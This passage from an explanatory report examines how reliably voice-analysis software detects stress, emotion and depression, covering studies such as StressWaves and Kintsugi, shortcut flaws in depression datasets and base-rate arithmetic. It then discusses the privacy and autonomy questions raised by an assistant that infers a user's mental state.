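| Jitter | Variation in pitch from one vibration to the next | A voice disorder |
| Shimmer | Variation in loudness from one vibration to the next | Hoarseness |
| Pause length | Silence between stretches of speech | Choosing a word |
| Loudness | The energy of the sound | Moving away from the microphone |

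Many newer systems use a neural network instead of a short list of this kind. The network converts the recording into hundreds of numbers, and a classifier learns which combinations go with a diagnosis. Most of the numbers have no simple meaning, so the developers can't easily tell whether the classifier responds to slowed speech or to something else in the recording.

### Emotion in the tone or in the words

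Research on recognising momentary emotions from speech still depends heavily on actors. Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 papers on the subject in *Unrequited Emotions*. Nearly two-thirds used at least one of six popular datasets, four of which consist of acted speech. Researchers often describe the task as identifying what the speaker truly feels, but people other than the speakers often supplied or checked the emotion labels.

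The mismatch was clearest in health research. Sixteen of the papers gave healthcare, almost always mental health, as a reason for the work, and 11 of those tested their systems almost entirely on acted speech. The most common reason researchers gave was to make machines respond better to people, but none of the six datasets was built for that purpose, though Wong and colleagues acknowledge that shared datasets help researchers compare their systems. They also cite evidence that people express emotion more subtly to a chatbot than to another person, so a model trained on acted speech may miss much of the emotion people express when they talk to an assistant at home.

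Audio language models can also infer a speaker's emotion from the words. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving models a transcript as well as the recording of neutral sentences spoken in emotional voices. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved modestly, to 41.7%, but several other models did worse than with the recording alone, apparently because the neutral words misled them. Gemini used both sources effectively when the words and the voice expressed the same emotion, but the two conflict when someone says "I'm fine" in a flat voice. Newer models may handle such conflicts much better.

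### Two tests of stress

The health insurer Cigna put a voice test called StressWaves on its website and described it as "clinical grade". A user chooses one of eight questions and talks for at least a minute. The software analyses the sound and the words, then gives a numerical stress score and a rating of low, moderate or high.

Yawer, Liss and Berisha (2023), in *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress*, asked 60 people to take the AI stress test twice within ten minutes, using the same headset in a quiet room. People's stress should change little in that time, so their two scores should nearly match. But the intraclass correlation between the scores was −0.106. This measure is 1 when repeated scores match perfectly and about 0 when one person's two scores are no more alike than two different people's scores.

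The participants also completed the Perceived Stress Scale, a standard ten-question self-report. Its correlation with their average StressWaves score was 0.20, too weak to be statistically significant in a group of this size.

All but one of the participants chose a different question the second time they used StressWaves, and the change of topic may have altered the score, since the software analyses words. But a score that changes with the topic is a poor measure of stress. Some of the disagreement with the standard questionnaire may arise because it asks about the past month, while a voice might reflect only the present moment. Cigna invited the comparison, though, by giving users verdicts about their "day-to-day" pressure. Two of the three researchers own shares in a speech analytics company, a financial interest in the subject. The repeatability result is still hard to explain away,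 because it compares the tool only with itself.

In a much larger study, Topalian and colleagues looked for signs of everyday stress in recordings that 4,155 people made, in French or English, on their own phones, tablets or computers. They rated their stress from 1 to 5, read aloud a passage from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and held the sound "aaah" for as long as they could. Everyone who used the same language read the same words, so any link with stress had to come from the voice.

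The researchers found a few links, but none that held across languages, genders or tasks:

| Group | Higher stress went with, when reading | Higher stress went with, when holding "aaah" |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking women | Changes in two measures of articulation | No change |
| French-speaking women | Falling or flatter pitch, more shimmer, shorter pauses, less regular vocal-fold vibration | A louder voice |
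| English-speaking men | No change | Lower and steadier pitch |
| French-speaking men | No change | No change |

Some of these results contradict laboratory research, in which pitch usually rises under stress. An assistant that treated rising pitch as a sign of stress would have been wrong about the English-speaking men in this study.

The results may conflict because laboratory studies usually record the same person before and after something stressful, such as giving a speech, while Topalian and colleagues compared different people, whose voices already differ. They also asked about stress "these days", which covers more than the moment of recording. And they adjusted their results for depression, fatigue and well-being, which would have removed any change in the voice that stress shares with them. If comparing different people hid the effect, an assistant that could compare a user's voice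 with how it normally sounds might do better. Topalian and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time, but one such study they cite found no link between pitch and stress, either between people or within the same person.

### The Kintsugi study of depression

The best-known attempt to detect depression from a voice came from Kintsugi, a Californian start-up. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) tested Kintsugi's software on adults in the United States and Canada recruited through social media. Three of the five researchers worked for the company and owned equity in it.

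Each participant filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression that gives a score from 0 to 27. The researchers counted a score of 10 or more as moderate to severe depression. After the questionnaire, participants answered the question "How was your day?" in English for at least 25 seconds. The researchers trained the software on recordings from 10,442 people and tested it on 4,456 others.

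The software gave each recording a score between 0 and 1. It reported signs of depression if the score was above 0.5631 and no signs if it was below 0.4449. If the score was in between, the software gave no verdict and recommended further evaluation.

Among the 3,536 people who got a verdict, sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity was 73.5%. These figures exclude the other 920 people, about 20% of the total, whom the software marked as uncertain. The published percentages imply that it gave a correct verdict to about 58% of everyone in the validation set. Declining to answer is reasonable for a tool that passes doubtful cases to a clinician, but a home assistant can't do that.

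Many of the errors were less serious than they appear from the percentages. Half of the people the software wrongly flagged had some symptoms, with scores of 7 or more on the questionnaire. The people it missed were a greater concern, because half had scored 13 or more, well above the cut-off.

The study can't show that the software finds depression that people hide. It checked the software against a self-report questionnaire, so anyone who concealed their symptoms counted as not depressed, and flagging them would have counted as an error. The questionnaire is also imperfect, with a sensitivity and specificity that Mazur and colleagues put at 88%. Just over 45% of participants scored above 10 on it, far more than in the general population, so a larger share of the software's flags would be wrong among ordinary users.

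The software also missed a larger share of depressed men than depressed women, and wrongly flagged a larger share of women than men. Its sensitivity was 74.0% for women and 59.3% for men, while its specificity was 68.9% for women and 83.9% for men. One would expect this if the software generally gave men lower scores. Mazur and colleagues cite research suggesting that an algorithm can learn to treat a masculine voice as a sign that someone isn't depressed, because depression is less common among men.

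Kintsugi said its software analysed how people spoke, regardless of what they said, but the study's supplement makes this hard to confirm. Mazur and colleagues fed the software acoustic measurements, a 512-number profile of the speaker's voice, and the output of data2vec, a neural network also used for speech recognition. That output can retain information about the words. Someone describing a terrible day might therefore have scored higher partly because of what they said.

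### Why Kintsugi closed

Kintsugi announced on February 11, 2026, that it was ending its commercial operations, according to AI Directory. Nico, in *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter about failed start-ups, describes an unfinished FDA clearance process rather than a rejection. Nico writes that the company had waited nearly four years and spent more than $16 million on the process, and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish.

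Kintsugi ran out of money while waiting for its final submission, according to Hart's (2026) article for The Verge, *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, which adds that government shutdowns had slowed the process. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory advice, states that Kintsugi never filed its request for De Novo classification, the FDA's route for new kinds of lower-risk device. Grace Chang, the founder, blamed "a distressed market" in her closing letter. The FDA never endorsed the software, but none of these accounts reports a refusal, so the closure is not evidence that the FDA found it inaccurate.

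Kintsugi released most of its technology for anyone to use. Hart points out that an employer or insurer could now run it without a clinic's safeguards, although Chang told him that underuse was the more realistic risk.

### How a model can score well without hearing depression

Kintsugi's results look poor beside the accuracies above 90% that many research papers report for detecting depression from speech. Three papers from 2026 suggest that some of the higher figures come from flaws in the tests.

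One flaw is letting the same speakers appear in both the training and the test data. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, using a widely used set of recorded interviews called DAIC-WOZ. They used data from 189 people, 56 of whom counted as depressed on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its item on suicidal thoughts. The researchers cut each person's single interview into short segments.

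They set aside 38 speakers and put half of each one's segments into a test set. They then trained the same model in two ways, using 5,117 segments each time, and tested both versions on that set. One training set contained only other people's voices. In the other, the researchers replaced 714 of those segments with the remaining segments from the 38 test speakers.

The model was 97.65% accurate when it had already heard the test speakers and 58.74% accurate when it hadn't. In the first case, it could learn that a certain voice belonged to a depressed person and give the same answer when it heard that voice again. The speaker could be identified from the model's internal features with 90.95% accuracy, compared with 2.63% for guessing among the 38 people. About 70% of the people in the dataset were not depressed, so if the test group was similar, a program that always answered "not depressed"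 would have beaten the model's accuracy on new speakers.

Yeh and colleagues then trained the model to discard information about speakers' identity. This reduced speaker identification to 67.25%, but accuracy on new speakers rose only to 62.36%. Voices alone may not explain the size of the original gap, since two segments of one interview also share a room, a microphone and a topic.

This problem can remain even when an assistant talks to the same user every day and is supposed to know the speaker. In a dataset with one interview per person, nobody's diagnosis changes. A model that had learned to recognise a user and repeat an old label would keep reporting depression after the user had recovered.

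The background of a recording can also reveal the diagnosis. If researchers record patients in a clinic with a humming ventilator and healthy volunteers in a quiet office, software could separate the two groups by the hum. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, checked for this by training classifiers on the silence in five sets of clinical recordings, including an extended version of the DAIC interviews with 275 people. They removed everything that speech-detection software identified as speech. They also tried using only the first second of each recording, which contained no speech in 84% of the DAIC interviews.

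The table gives weighted F1 scores for detecting depression with three ways of extracting features. These scores account for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Features | Full recording | Silence only | First second only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,373 acoustic measurements | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 88 acoustic measurements | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Neural network (wav2vec 2.0) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

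Silence did as well as speech in two of the three rows, but the depression result is weaker than it appears. Of the 275 people, 209 were not depressed, so a program that called everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.66. Where silence and speech both scored 0.66 or 0.67, the classifier may have learned almost nothing from either. The scores of 0.74 and 0.75 are only a little better.

The evidence is stronger for other conditions. Jouaiti and Ma cite an earlier study that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of one dataset. In their own tests on recordings of people who stutter, silence alone was enough to identify where a recording was made, with a score of 0.89. They note that their results don't prove that all of a classifier's success comes from such clues.

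Combining datasets creates another shortcut. Researchers often do this because each one is small, but the share of people with depression can differ greatly between them. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection*, combined five:

| Dataset | Language | People | Depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Androids-Read | Italian | 112 | 58 (52%) |
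| DAIC-WOZ | English | 141 | 41 (29%) |
| EATD | Mandarin | 162 | 30 (19%) |
| MPDD-Elderly | Mandarin | 87 | 11 (13%) |
| MPDD-Young | Mandarin | 88 | 10 (11%) |

Now imagine a program that ignores the speech and knows only which dataset each person came from. It gives everyone a score equal to that dataset's share of depressed people, so every Italian speaker gets 0.52. The usual measure of such a program is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without depression, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. For this program,

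$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_j P_j\left(\sum_{k:\,p_k<p_j} N_k+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k:\,p_k=p_j} N_k\right)$$

Here $P_j$ is the number of depressed people in dataset $j$, $N_k$ is the number of people without depression in dataset $k$, and $p$ is a dataset's share of depressed people. $P$ and $N$ are the totals, 150 and 440. Each depressed Italian speaker ranks above the 386 people without depression in the other four datasets and ties with the 54 in their own. Each tie counts as half, so the score is 413 out of 440. Averaging over all 150 depressed people gives an AUC of 0.697.

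Real models can use the same shortcut, because a simple classifier could tell from the sound which dataset a recording came from with at least 97.5% accuracy. When Polak and colleagues mixed the five datasets for training and testing, six ways of representing speech gave AUCs between 0.63 and 0.73. When they trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, the AUCs fell to between 0.43 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

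Some of that fall was due to language rather than the shortcut, since a model tested on the Italian recordings had not been trained on any Italian. To isolate the shortcut's effect, Polak and colleagues removed people until every dataset had the same share of people with depression. For one representation, the gap between the two kinds of test shrank from 0.206 to 0.023. Removing a similar number of people without equalising the shares made almost no difference.

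The Kintsugi study avoided at least the first of these flaws, because each of its 14,898 recordings came from a different person. The participants also recorded themselves wherever they were, so a model could not identify the patients by the hum of a single clinic. Its figures of 71% and 74% are therefore more believable than 97%.

### Depression in real telephone calls

The strongest evidence for the technology comes from longer conversations. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, studied 2,086 recorded calls between patients and case managers at an American health organisation. During each call, the case manager read out the depression questionnaire. The researchers cut that part from the recording and used a model to estimate the patient's score from the rest.

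They also withheld the scores for 671 of the calls until the model had produced its estimates, so nobody could adjust it to fit the answers. On those calls the AUC was between 0.79 and 0.83, depending on the cut-off for depression. The estimates were off by an average of 4.06 points on a scale from 0 to 24. Judging by how widely the scores varied, giving every patient the average score would have produced an error of roughly 5 points. The model is therefore useful for ranking patients by likely severity, but it gives only a rough estimate for any one patient. Its performance was reasonably consistent across age groups, both sexes, and levels of social disadvantage.

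This test was realistic because the patients had called or answered the phone for other reasons, and it is good evidence that a conversation contains information about depression. It doesn't show how much of that information was in the tone. Karlin and colleagues evaluated a speech and language model, which could also have used what patients said, such as that they weren't sleeping or had stopped seeing friends. Comparing it with a model run on the transcripts alone would show how much the sound added.

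Words are a known shortcut in the DAIC interviews too. Li and colleagues examined nearly ten thousand utterances and found that depressed participants used negative language much more often. A model trained on these interviews can learn to detect gloomy sentences and miss depression in someone who talks cheerfully, which Li and colleagues call camouflaged depression. A model they trained to ignore both the words and the speaker's identity still reached an AUC of 0.693, so some of the information seems to be in the sound.

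They then used a speech synthesiser to produce cheerful or neutral sentences in depressed-sounding voices, and added these to the training data of three other models. This improved the models' scores by 5% to 12%. It is a sensible way to train a model to use tone, but the combinations were synthetic, so the gain doesn't show that software can recognise depression in real people who are hiding it.

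An assistant has access to both tone and words, so it may not need to separate them, but the distinction affects what it can claim. If most of its accuracy comes from words, it is largely summarising what the user chose to say, and it will be least accurate with users who chose not to talk about their mental state.

### Accents, speech disorders and illness

Some people sound depressed for reasons unrelated to mood. Parkinson's disease can alter loudness, pitch, articulation and speaking rate, and slower thinking can leave a person searching for words. Dysarthria, difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech, often makes a voice hoarse and monotonous. It can follow a stroke or accompany cerebral palsy or multiple sclerosis. A quiet, flat voice with long pauses could therefore be a sign of depression, a neurological condition, or both.

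Mazur and colleagues collected no information about other illnesses, so Kintsugi's study can't show how often its software confused them with depression. Smoking and common illnesses such as laryngitis also affect the voice.

Accents and age cause further errors. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier findings that speech-recognition software makes more mistakes with Scottish English, African American English, non-native accents, children and older people. Those findings concern transcription, but an assistant that mishears the words will also misjudge any feeling it infers from them. The paper also cites evidence that emotion-recognition software is more accurate with women's voices than with men's.

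In the Kintsugi study, race made less difference than sex. Sensitivity ranged from 67% for Asian or Pacific Islander participants to 80% for Hispanic or Latine participants, but these groups were small and the margins of error overlapped. Less is known about the effect of language. Kintsugi told an FDA advisory committee that its product was "language-agnostic, and invisible to the patient", but the published study used only English. Nicholas Cummins, who studies speech analysis at King's College London, told Hart that depression appears differently across individuals, languages and cultures, and said voice-based systems carry a reasonable risk of error.

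An assistant could reduce some of these errors by learning how each user normally sounds. This would help with a stable accent or a long-standing speech disorder, but a cold or the onset of Parkinson's disease would still register as a change.

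## How often would an assistant be wrong if it acted on these signals?

Kintsugi's depression software had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 74%, but how often its flags are right also depends on the base rate. The share of flagged people who have the condition is the *positive predictive value* (PPV):

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{base rate})}$$

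If 100 of 1,000 users are depressed, the software flags 71 of those 100. It also flags 26% of the other 900, or 234 people, so only 71 of its 305 flags (23%) are right. If 50 of the 1,000 are depressed, about 13% of the flags are right. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, the share of correct flags was higher, at 69%, because almost half the sample scored as depressed.

A flag still raises the chance that a user is depressed from 10% to 23%, and a clear result lowers it to 4%. Established screening tests have the same problem. If these 1,000 users took the PHQ-9 questionnaire, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 88%, only 45% of those flagged would be depressed. But a doctor can follow up a high score with an interview, so a wrong flag may lead only to a conversation.

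The calculation so far gives everyone a verdict, while Kintsugi's software gave none to about 21% of people. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Mazur Supplemental Materials*, report that this uncertain group had an average PHQ-9 score of 9.7, the same as the whole validation set. Uncertain results therefore probably fell about equally on depressed people and others. On that assumption, the 1,000 users divide like this:

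| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 186 |
| No verdict | 21 | 186 |
| Cleared | 23 | 528 |

The share of correct flags is still 23%, but the software now finds only 56 of the 100 depressed users. An assistant also has to decide how to treat the 207 people without a verdict. Flagging them all lowers the share of correct flags to 17%, while clearing them all means missing 44 depressed users in total.

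### Checking every week

An assistant could repeat the test every week. If the checks were independent, a user who wasn't depressed would have a 0.74⁴, or about 30%, chance of getting through four weeks without a false flag. Over a year, they could expect 13 or 14 false flags.

If the weekly checks were independent, the assistant could also reduce false alarms by waiting until it had flagged someone in at least three weeks out of four. About 67% of depressed users would meet that standard, but fewer than 6% of other users would. If 100 of 1,000 users were depressed, 57% of the people it singled out would be depressed, instead of 23%.

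In practice, repeated checks on the same person aren't independent, because much of what software measures in a voice is a lasting property of the speaker. In *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) measured pitch, pitch range, loudness and word duration in 13,600 daily video diaries by 219 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. When they split each person's recordings into two sets and averaged the measurements in each, the two averages correlated at about 0.98 across speakers. But daily changes in a person's voice had almost no relation to that day's symptoms of post-traumatic stress (correlations between −0.03 and 0.04).

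A neural network might find something that those four simple features miss. Still, a healthy user with a quiet, flat voice could get a false flag nearly every week while another user never gets one. In the extreme case, where the software always gives the same person the same result, 74% of healthy users would never get a false flag and 26% would get one every time. Waiting for three flags out of four would then be no more accurate than acting on one, and only 23% of the people flagged would be depressed.

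*Validating Biobehavioral Technologies for Use in Clinical Psychiatry* reports that most vocal features were very stable within clinical interviews but unstable across recordings from patients' daily lives. Changes of setting would therefore probably make an assistant's errors vary somewhat from week to week. A developer can't tell from a single accuracy figure how much repeated checks would help, and would have to follow the same users over time to find out.

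### When a weak signal is enough

Whether a 23% chance of depression justifies a response depends on what the response is. Let $p$ be the probability that the user is depressed, $B$ the benefit of acting if they are, and $C$ the cost of acting if they aren't. Acting gains $pB$ on average and loses $(1-p)C$, so it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

The values below are made up, but their order seems plausible.

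| Response | Benefit if right | Cost if wrong | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softening the tone | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Asking a question | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Suggesting help | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Alerting someone else | 50 | 450 | 90% |

With these values, a flag that is right 23% of the time justifies a gentler tone and a question such as "How have you been lately?" It doesn't justify suggesting a therapist, much less messaging the user's sister. An unnecessary question wastes a few seconds, but the user can't undo a wrong alert, which could damage their relationships or their job. If the user's life were at risk, an alert would do far more good, but such emergencies are much rarer than depression.

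Asking a question also gives the assistant new evidence, an advantage the formula leaves out. If the user says they have slept badly for weeks and stopped enjoying things, the probability may rise above 33%, which would make it reasonable to suggest help.

In this example, the assistant does not need the voice analysis to choose a gentler tone. Since 10% of users are depressed, which already exceeds the 9% threshold, it could speak gently to everyone. The analysis matters most for deciding whether to ask the question, because the 20% threshold lies between the 4% chance of depression for a cleared user and the 23% chance for a flagged one. If only 5% of users were depressed, a flagged user would have a 13% chance of depression, which is too low to justify even the question.

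A question that is harmless once becomes tiresome if a healthy user hears it every week, which would be common if an assistant kept misreading the same speakers. After each "no, I'm fine," the assistant should therefore require stronger evidence before asking again.

Some researchers already weigh errors by their consequences. *Using valence and arousal scoring in speech to detect depressive symptoms*, a study of family caregivers, uses a function for the expected loss from misclassifying someone. To weigh an assistant's errors this way, a developer would need to know how users react to right and wrong responses.

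### How people react to assistants that respond to emotion

In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) had 20 people, aged 22 to 90, each hold two conversations of about five minutes with a humanoid robot. The robot took the initiative, using anecdotes and questions to evoke a particular emotion. Meanwhile, a program classified the person's facial expression, and a language model estimated their emotion from their words. Afterwards, participants said what they had felt.

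The facial program's labels matched these self-reports 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The 23.8% excludes feelings the program had no label for, such as calm and attention. The program labelled 25 of the 40 expressions as disgust or anger. Participants reported disgust only once, so at least 13 of its 14 "disgust" labels were wrong. Dragut and colleagues attribute these errors to a "poker face" effect, in which people look serious because they are concentrating on talking to a machine. The effect may be stronger in a laboratory.

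The language model did better, with 45% agreement, but a program that always answered "happy" would have scored 35%. The model tended to confuse the topic with the speaker's present feelings, so it could classify someone as afraid when they were cheerfully describing a past scare.

Dragut and colleagues don't describe the robot using the facial labels to choose its replies, so the study can't show how people would have reacted to errors in those labels. The robot did try to elicit an emotion in each conversation. Most people enjoyed it, and average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 after both conversations. But when the robot forced a joke or failed to adapt to someone's frustration, some people gave one-word answers or changed the subject.

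Participants also tended to agree that the robot understood their emotions, with average ratings of 3.6 out of 5 after the first conversation and 4.0 after the second. These ratings are poor evidence that the robot actually understood them. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of research on spoken assistants, warns against treating perceived empathy as evidence of understanding, and says that ratings from short sessions don't predict how people will feel about an assistant in the long term.

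Other studies have found limited benefits. In *The Impact of Emotional Feedback and Elaborated Feedback of a Pedagogical Agent*, learners were less confused when a computer tutor gave emotional feedback than when it was neutral, but the emotional feedback had no significant effect on their boredom, frustration, enjoyment or satisfaction. *Towards Understanding Emotional Intelligence for Behavior Change Chatbots* (2019) describes a chatbot that asked people about their mood around five times a day. People reported positive moods more often when it gave emotionally fitting replies, but weekly questionnaires showed no significant change in how they felt.

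People may also value support more when they have chosen it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants who talked to an AI for five minutes found it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. Afterwards, 70% chose an AI for sharing their emotions in future. But as the title says, the support was better only when chosen. This counts against an assistant that starts comforting someone because their voice sounded flat. *Advancing User-Voice Interaction* (2025) favours assistants that adapt to emotion, and recommends letting users set preferences for how the assistant responds.

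Some wrong labels do little harm. *Challenges in Providing Automatic Affective Feedback in Instant Messaging Applications* (2017) surveyed users of an app that marked chat messages with colours for different emotions. Only 25% agreed that the app predicted the colours correctly, but 70% disagreed that wrong colours harmed their chats, and half found the correct ones helpful. An assistant that only makes its tone slightly gentler might be similarly harmless, but labelling the user's own feelings can be more upsetting.

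### When a label changes what people report

*Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing* (Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 22 people used a commercial program that labels emotions from faces. Over about a week, they photographed themselves, wrote down how they felt, and then saw the program's labels. One man took repeated labels of "disgust" as an insult and wondered whether they meant that he was disgusting. The program labelled another man "suspicious", and he remembered getting into trouble at school because of how his face looked.

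Others doubted themselves. The program often labelled one woman sad when she wasn't, and she said this made her "doubt myself a little bit". Another decided that her resting face must look sad and that the program wasn't making an error. She may have been right about her face, but the program was supposed to estimate her feelings.

Software can make the same kind of persistent error with voices. *Speejis* (2025) tested software that added emojis to voice messages according to the emotion it detected. It kept marking one speaker as sad, but the speaker said "that is not my feeling" and explained that this was just how they spoke. Another speaker expected a mismatch but found that the emoji fit what they had meant.

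People sometimes accept a label for their feelings even when they have reason to doubt it. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) describes an experiment in which a system showed 64 people measurements of their skin's electrical conductance. It presented the data to some as a sign of being "stressed" and to others as a sign of being "alert and engaged", and gave the rest no interpretation. The wording significantly changed the emotions people reported. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had special access to their feelings.

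People may trust a display of their emotions even when it is vague. In *Tensions of Data-Driven Reflection*, Howell, Devendorf and colleagues (2018) gave 17 people a shirt with stripes that changed colour when their skin conductance rose. The designers made the display crude and ambiguous so that wearers would feel free to dismiss it. But over two days, participants rarely questioned its connection to their feelings, and some became insecure about how much they felt.

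Differences between the studies might explain why some people objected and others deferred. Participants in the 2024 study wrote down their feelings before they saw a label, and had to rate the label's accuracy. People can also easily compare a word like "disgust" with their own experience, but few know what their skin conductance ought to be. A spoken remark such as "you sound stressed" may have the drawbacks of both, because it names a feeling but gives the user no way to check the measurement behind it.

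This influence also makes an assistant's accuracy harder to measure. If it tells a user they sound stressed and asks whether that is right, a "yes" may partly result from the remark. A developer who counted these answers as confirmation would overestimate accuracy, and a model trained on them would learn from its own suggestions. An assistant's replies can also distort self-reports. One user of the 2019 mood chatbot found its responses to bad moods disheartening and became reluctant to report such moods.

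Alerts are riskier because a label can also influence other people. In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, viewers who saw an AI's estimate of another person's emotions shifted their impressions of that person slightly towards the estimate. If an assistant tells a user's sister that the user seems depressed, she may then hear depression in an ordinary phone call, so her agreement would be weak evidence that the assistant was right.

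An assistant can avoid some of these problems by asking how the user feels before it mentions any estimate, as the 2024 study did. The estimate then doesn't influence the user's answer, and the answer often makes the estimate unnecessary.

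## When does reading a user's state respect autonomy, and when does it violate it?

An assistant could estimate a user's mental state correctly and still treat them badly. Suppose a user says "I'm fine" while grieving over a divorce they have decided not to discuss. An assistant that infers the grief has learned something the user chose to keep private, and the company behind it could use that knowledge to influence what the user does next. Inferring the grief and using it to influence the user are separate wrongs, and they correspond to two senses of autonomy.

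### Two senses of autonomy

In one sense, autonomy is control over one's own choices. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, divide it into competency (the ability to deliberate and act on the result) and authenticity (the ability to reflect on one's values and goals and endorse them as one's own). Their standard is meant for ordinary people, who need only be able to give a rough account of their reasons if asked.

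The other sense is control over what people know of one's inner life. The legal scholar Alan Westin defined privacy in 1967 as the claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about oneself. Susser (2016), in *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship*, argues that this is incomplete because people also need a say in how others interpret what they learn. He imagines a student who always falls asleep in class. Her instructor has accurate information but assumes she parties too much, when in fact she works nights and looks after her son in the mornings. Susser calls shaping such interpretations "social self-authorship".

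Someone can violate one kind of autonomy without violating the other. A flatmate who secretly reads someone's diary and never mentions it doesn't influence that person's choices. A supermarket that puts chocolate beside the till influences its customers' choices without knowing anything about their inner lives. An assistant that infers moods could both intrude on users' inner lives and influence their choices.

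### Arguments for reading a user's state

People infer each other's feelings all the time, usually without asking. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the expressions a person *gives*, chiefly words meant to inform, from those they *give off*. A job candidate whose hand shakes gives off nervousness. Nobody can stop giving off such signs, and an interviewer who notices the shaking does nothing wrong.

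Noticing a feeling is not wrong in itself, but it doesn't follow that someone who may notice a sign may also search for it, record it or profit from it. A shopkeeper can hardly help seeing that a customer has been crying, but keeping a notebook of which customers had red eyes would need its own justification.

Ignoring distress can also be disrespectful. If a user sobs while asking how long to boil an egg, a breezy "seven minutes!" treats the sobbing as if it didn't matter. Most people would at least ask what was wrong. But this user isn't hiding anything, so the example supports responding to distress that anyone could hear, but not measuring tiny variations in pitch to find distress that no human listener would notice. The flat "I'm fine" is in between, since a close friend might notice the distress and a stranger might not.

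Some people can't put their state into words. Among them, the case for inferring it is strongest for people with advanced dementia, because an estimate of their pain doesn't contradict anything they have said, and without one the pain may go untreated. The case is weaker for people with alexithymia, who can usually say whether they want help naming their feelings. Some of them might welcome an assistant's guess, which justifies offering the feature to people who want it but not turning it on for everyone else.

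### How far an assistant resembles a perceptive friend

All three arguments are more persuasive if the assistant is like a perceptive friend. Kim's *GPT-6 Remembers You. But Who Owns Your Emotions?* contrasts a friend who senses sadness and sympathises with an AI that labels a face and voice "70% probability of sadness". The friend is guessing too, so the percentage matters less than what happens to the guess.

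Susser points out that only a limited number of people meet us face to face, and that they notice only some of what we give off and remember only some of what they notice. Software has no such limits unless its developer builds them in. A friend who noticed that someone was feeling low one day in March will probably have forgotten by summer, but the log described in Meta's patent application would still have a record of it. Deleting each estimate when the conversation ends would remove most of this difference.

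The problems caused by scale are harder to fix. If one friend mistakes a person's naturally flat voice for sadness, other friends may know better, but a widely used model would make the same mistake about that person in every conversation, and about everyone who sounds similar. A company can also compare each user with millions of others, and Susser and colleagues warn that such comparisons may reveal weaknesses people can't see in themselves.

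Being paid to attend to someone's feelings doesn't in itself violate their autonomy. A friend who sold information about people's moods to a shop would lose friends, but therapists charge for their time, keep notes and seldom share their own troubles, and their attention to a client's feelings can still respect the client's autonomy. Clients come for that attention, and therapists have a duty to put their clients' interests first. A therapist is therefore a better comparison than a friend, but a general assistant doesn't automatically meet the same standard, because someone who asks for a recipe hasn't come to have their feelings read.

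A person can see from a friend's face that the friend has noticed something, and can then explain, change the subject or leave. A user usually can't tell when an assistant has formed an impression. Susser thinks this is a deeper threat to privacy than losing control over information, because people can't correct an impression they don't know about. Some users may still prefer to cry in front of a device because it won't be shocked or tell their family. They have a good reason to invite the assistant to respond, but other users may not want it to.

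### First-person authority and its limits

Suppose a user says "I'm not angry" and the assistant estimates that they are. Ordinarily the user's word has a special standing, called *first-person authority*. One explanation is that only the user feels what they feel. The philosopher Richard Moran gives a different one in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) summarises his view as being that the authority comes from taking responsibility for one's own attitudes, and doesn't require infallible inner observation. A woman deciding whether she has forgiven her brother thinks about what he did and whether to go on holding it against him. When she says "I've forgiven him," she commits herself to treating him accordingly, whereas an assistant that contradicts her makes no such commitment.

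People have more authority over some of their mental states than others. It is hard to see how someone could sincerely say that their shoulder hurts and be mistaken. This authority must come from access to the pain, because nobody comes to be in pain by weighing reasons. Emotions fit Moran's account better, but people can misname them, for instance by mistaking jealousy for moral disapproval. With depression, a user has authority over whether everything feels grey but not over whether their symptoms meet the criteria for a diagnosis, so someone can honestly say "I'm just tired" and be depressed.

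People also deceive themselves. A father may insist he is delighted about his daughter's move abroad but snap at anyone who mentions it, and his friends may realise he is upset before he does. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Privacy of the Self in a Culture of Exposure* (2019) presents the psychoanalytic view that there is more to everyone's inner life than they know.

None of this gives an assistant the father's authority. His friends have months of behaviour to go on and know how close he is to his daughter. An assistant with a camera has much less, and testing it against self-reports can't justify overruling a self-report. Correcting people who are unsure what they feel is also risky, because some may set aside their own judgement, as participants in the skin-conductance experiment did. A wrong label may most easily mislead the users whose self-reports are least reliable.

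### Choosing what to reveal

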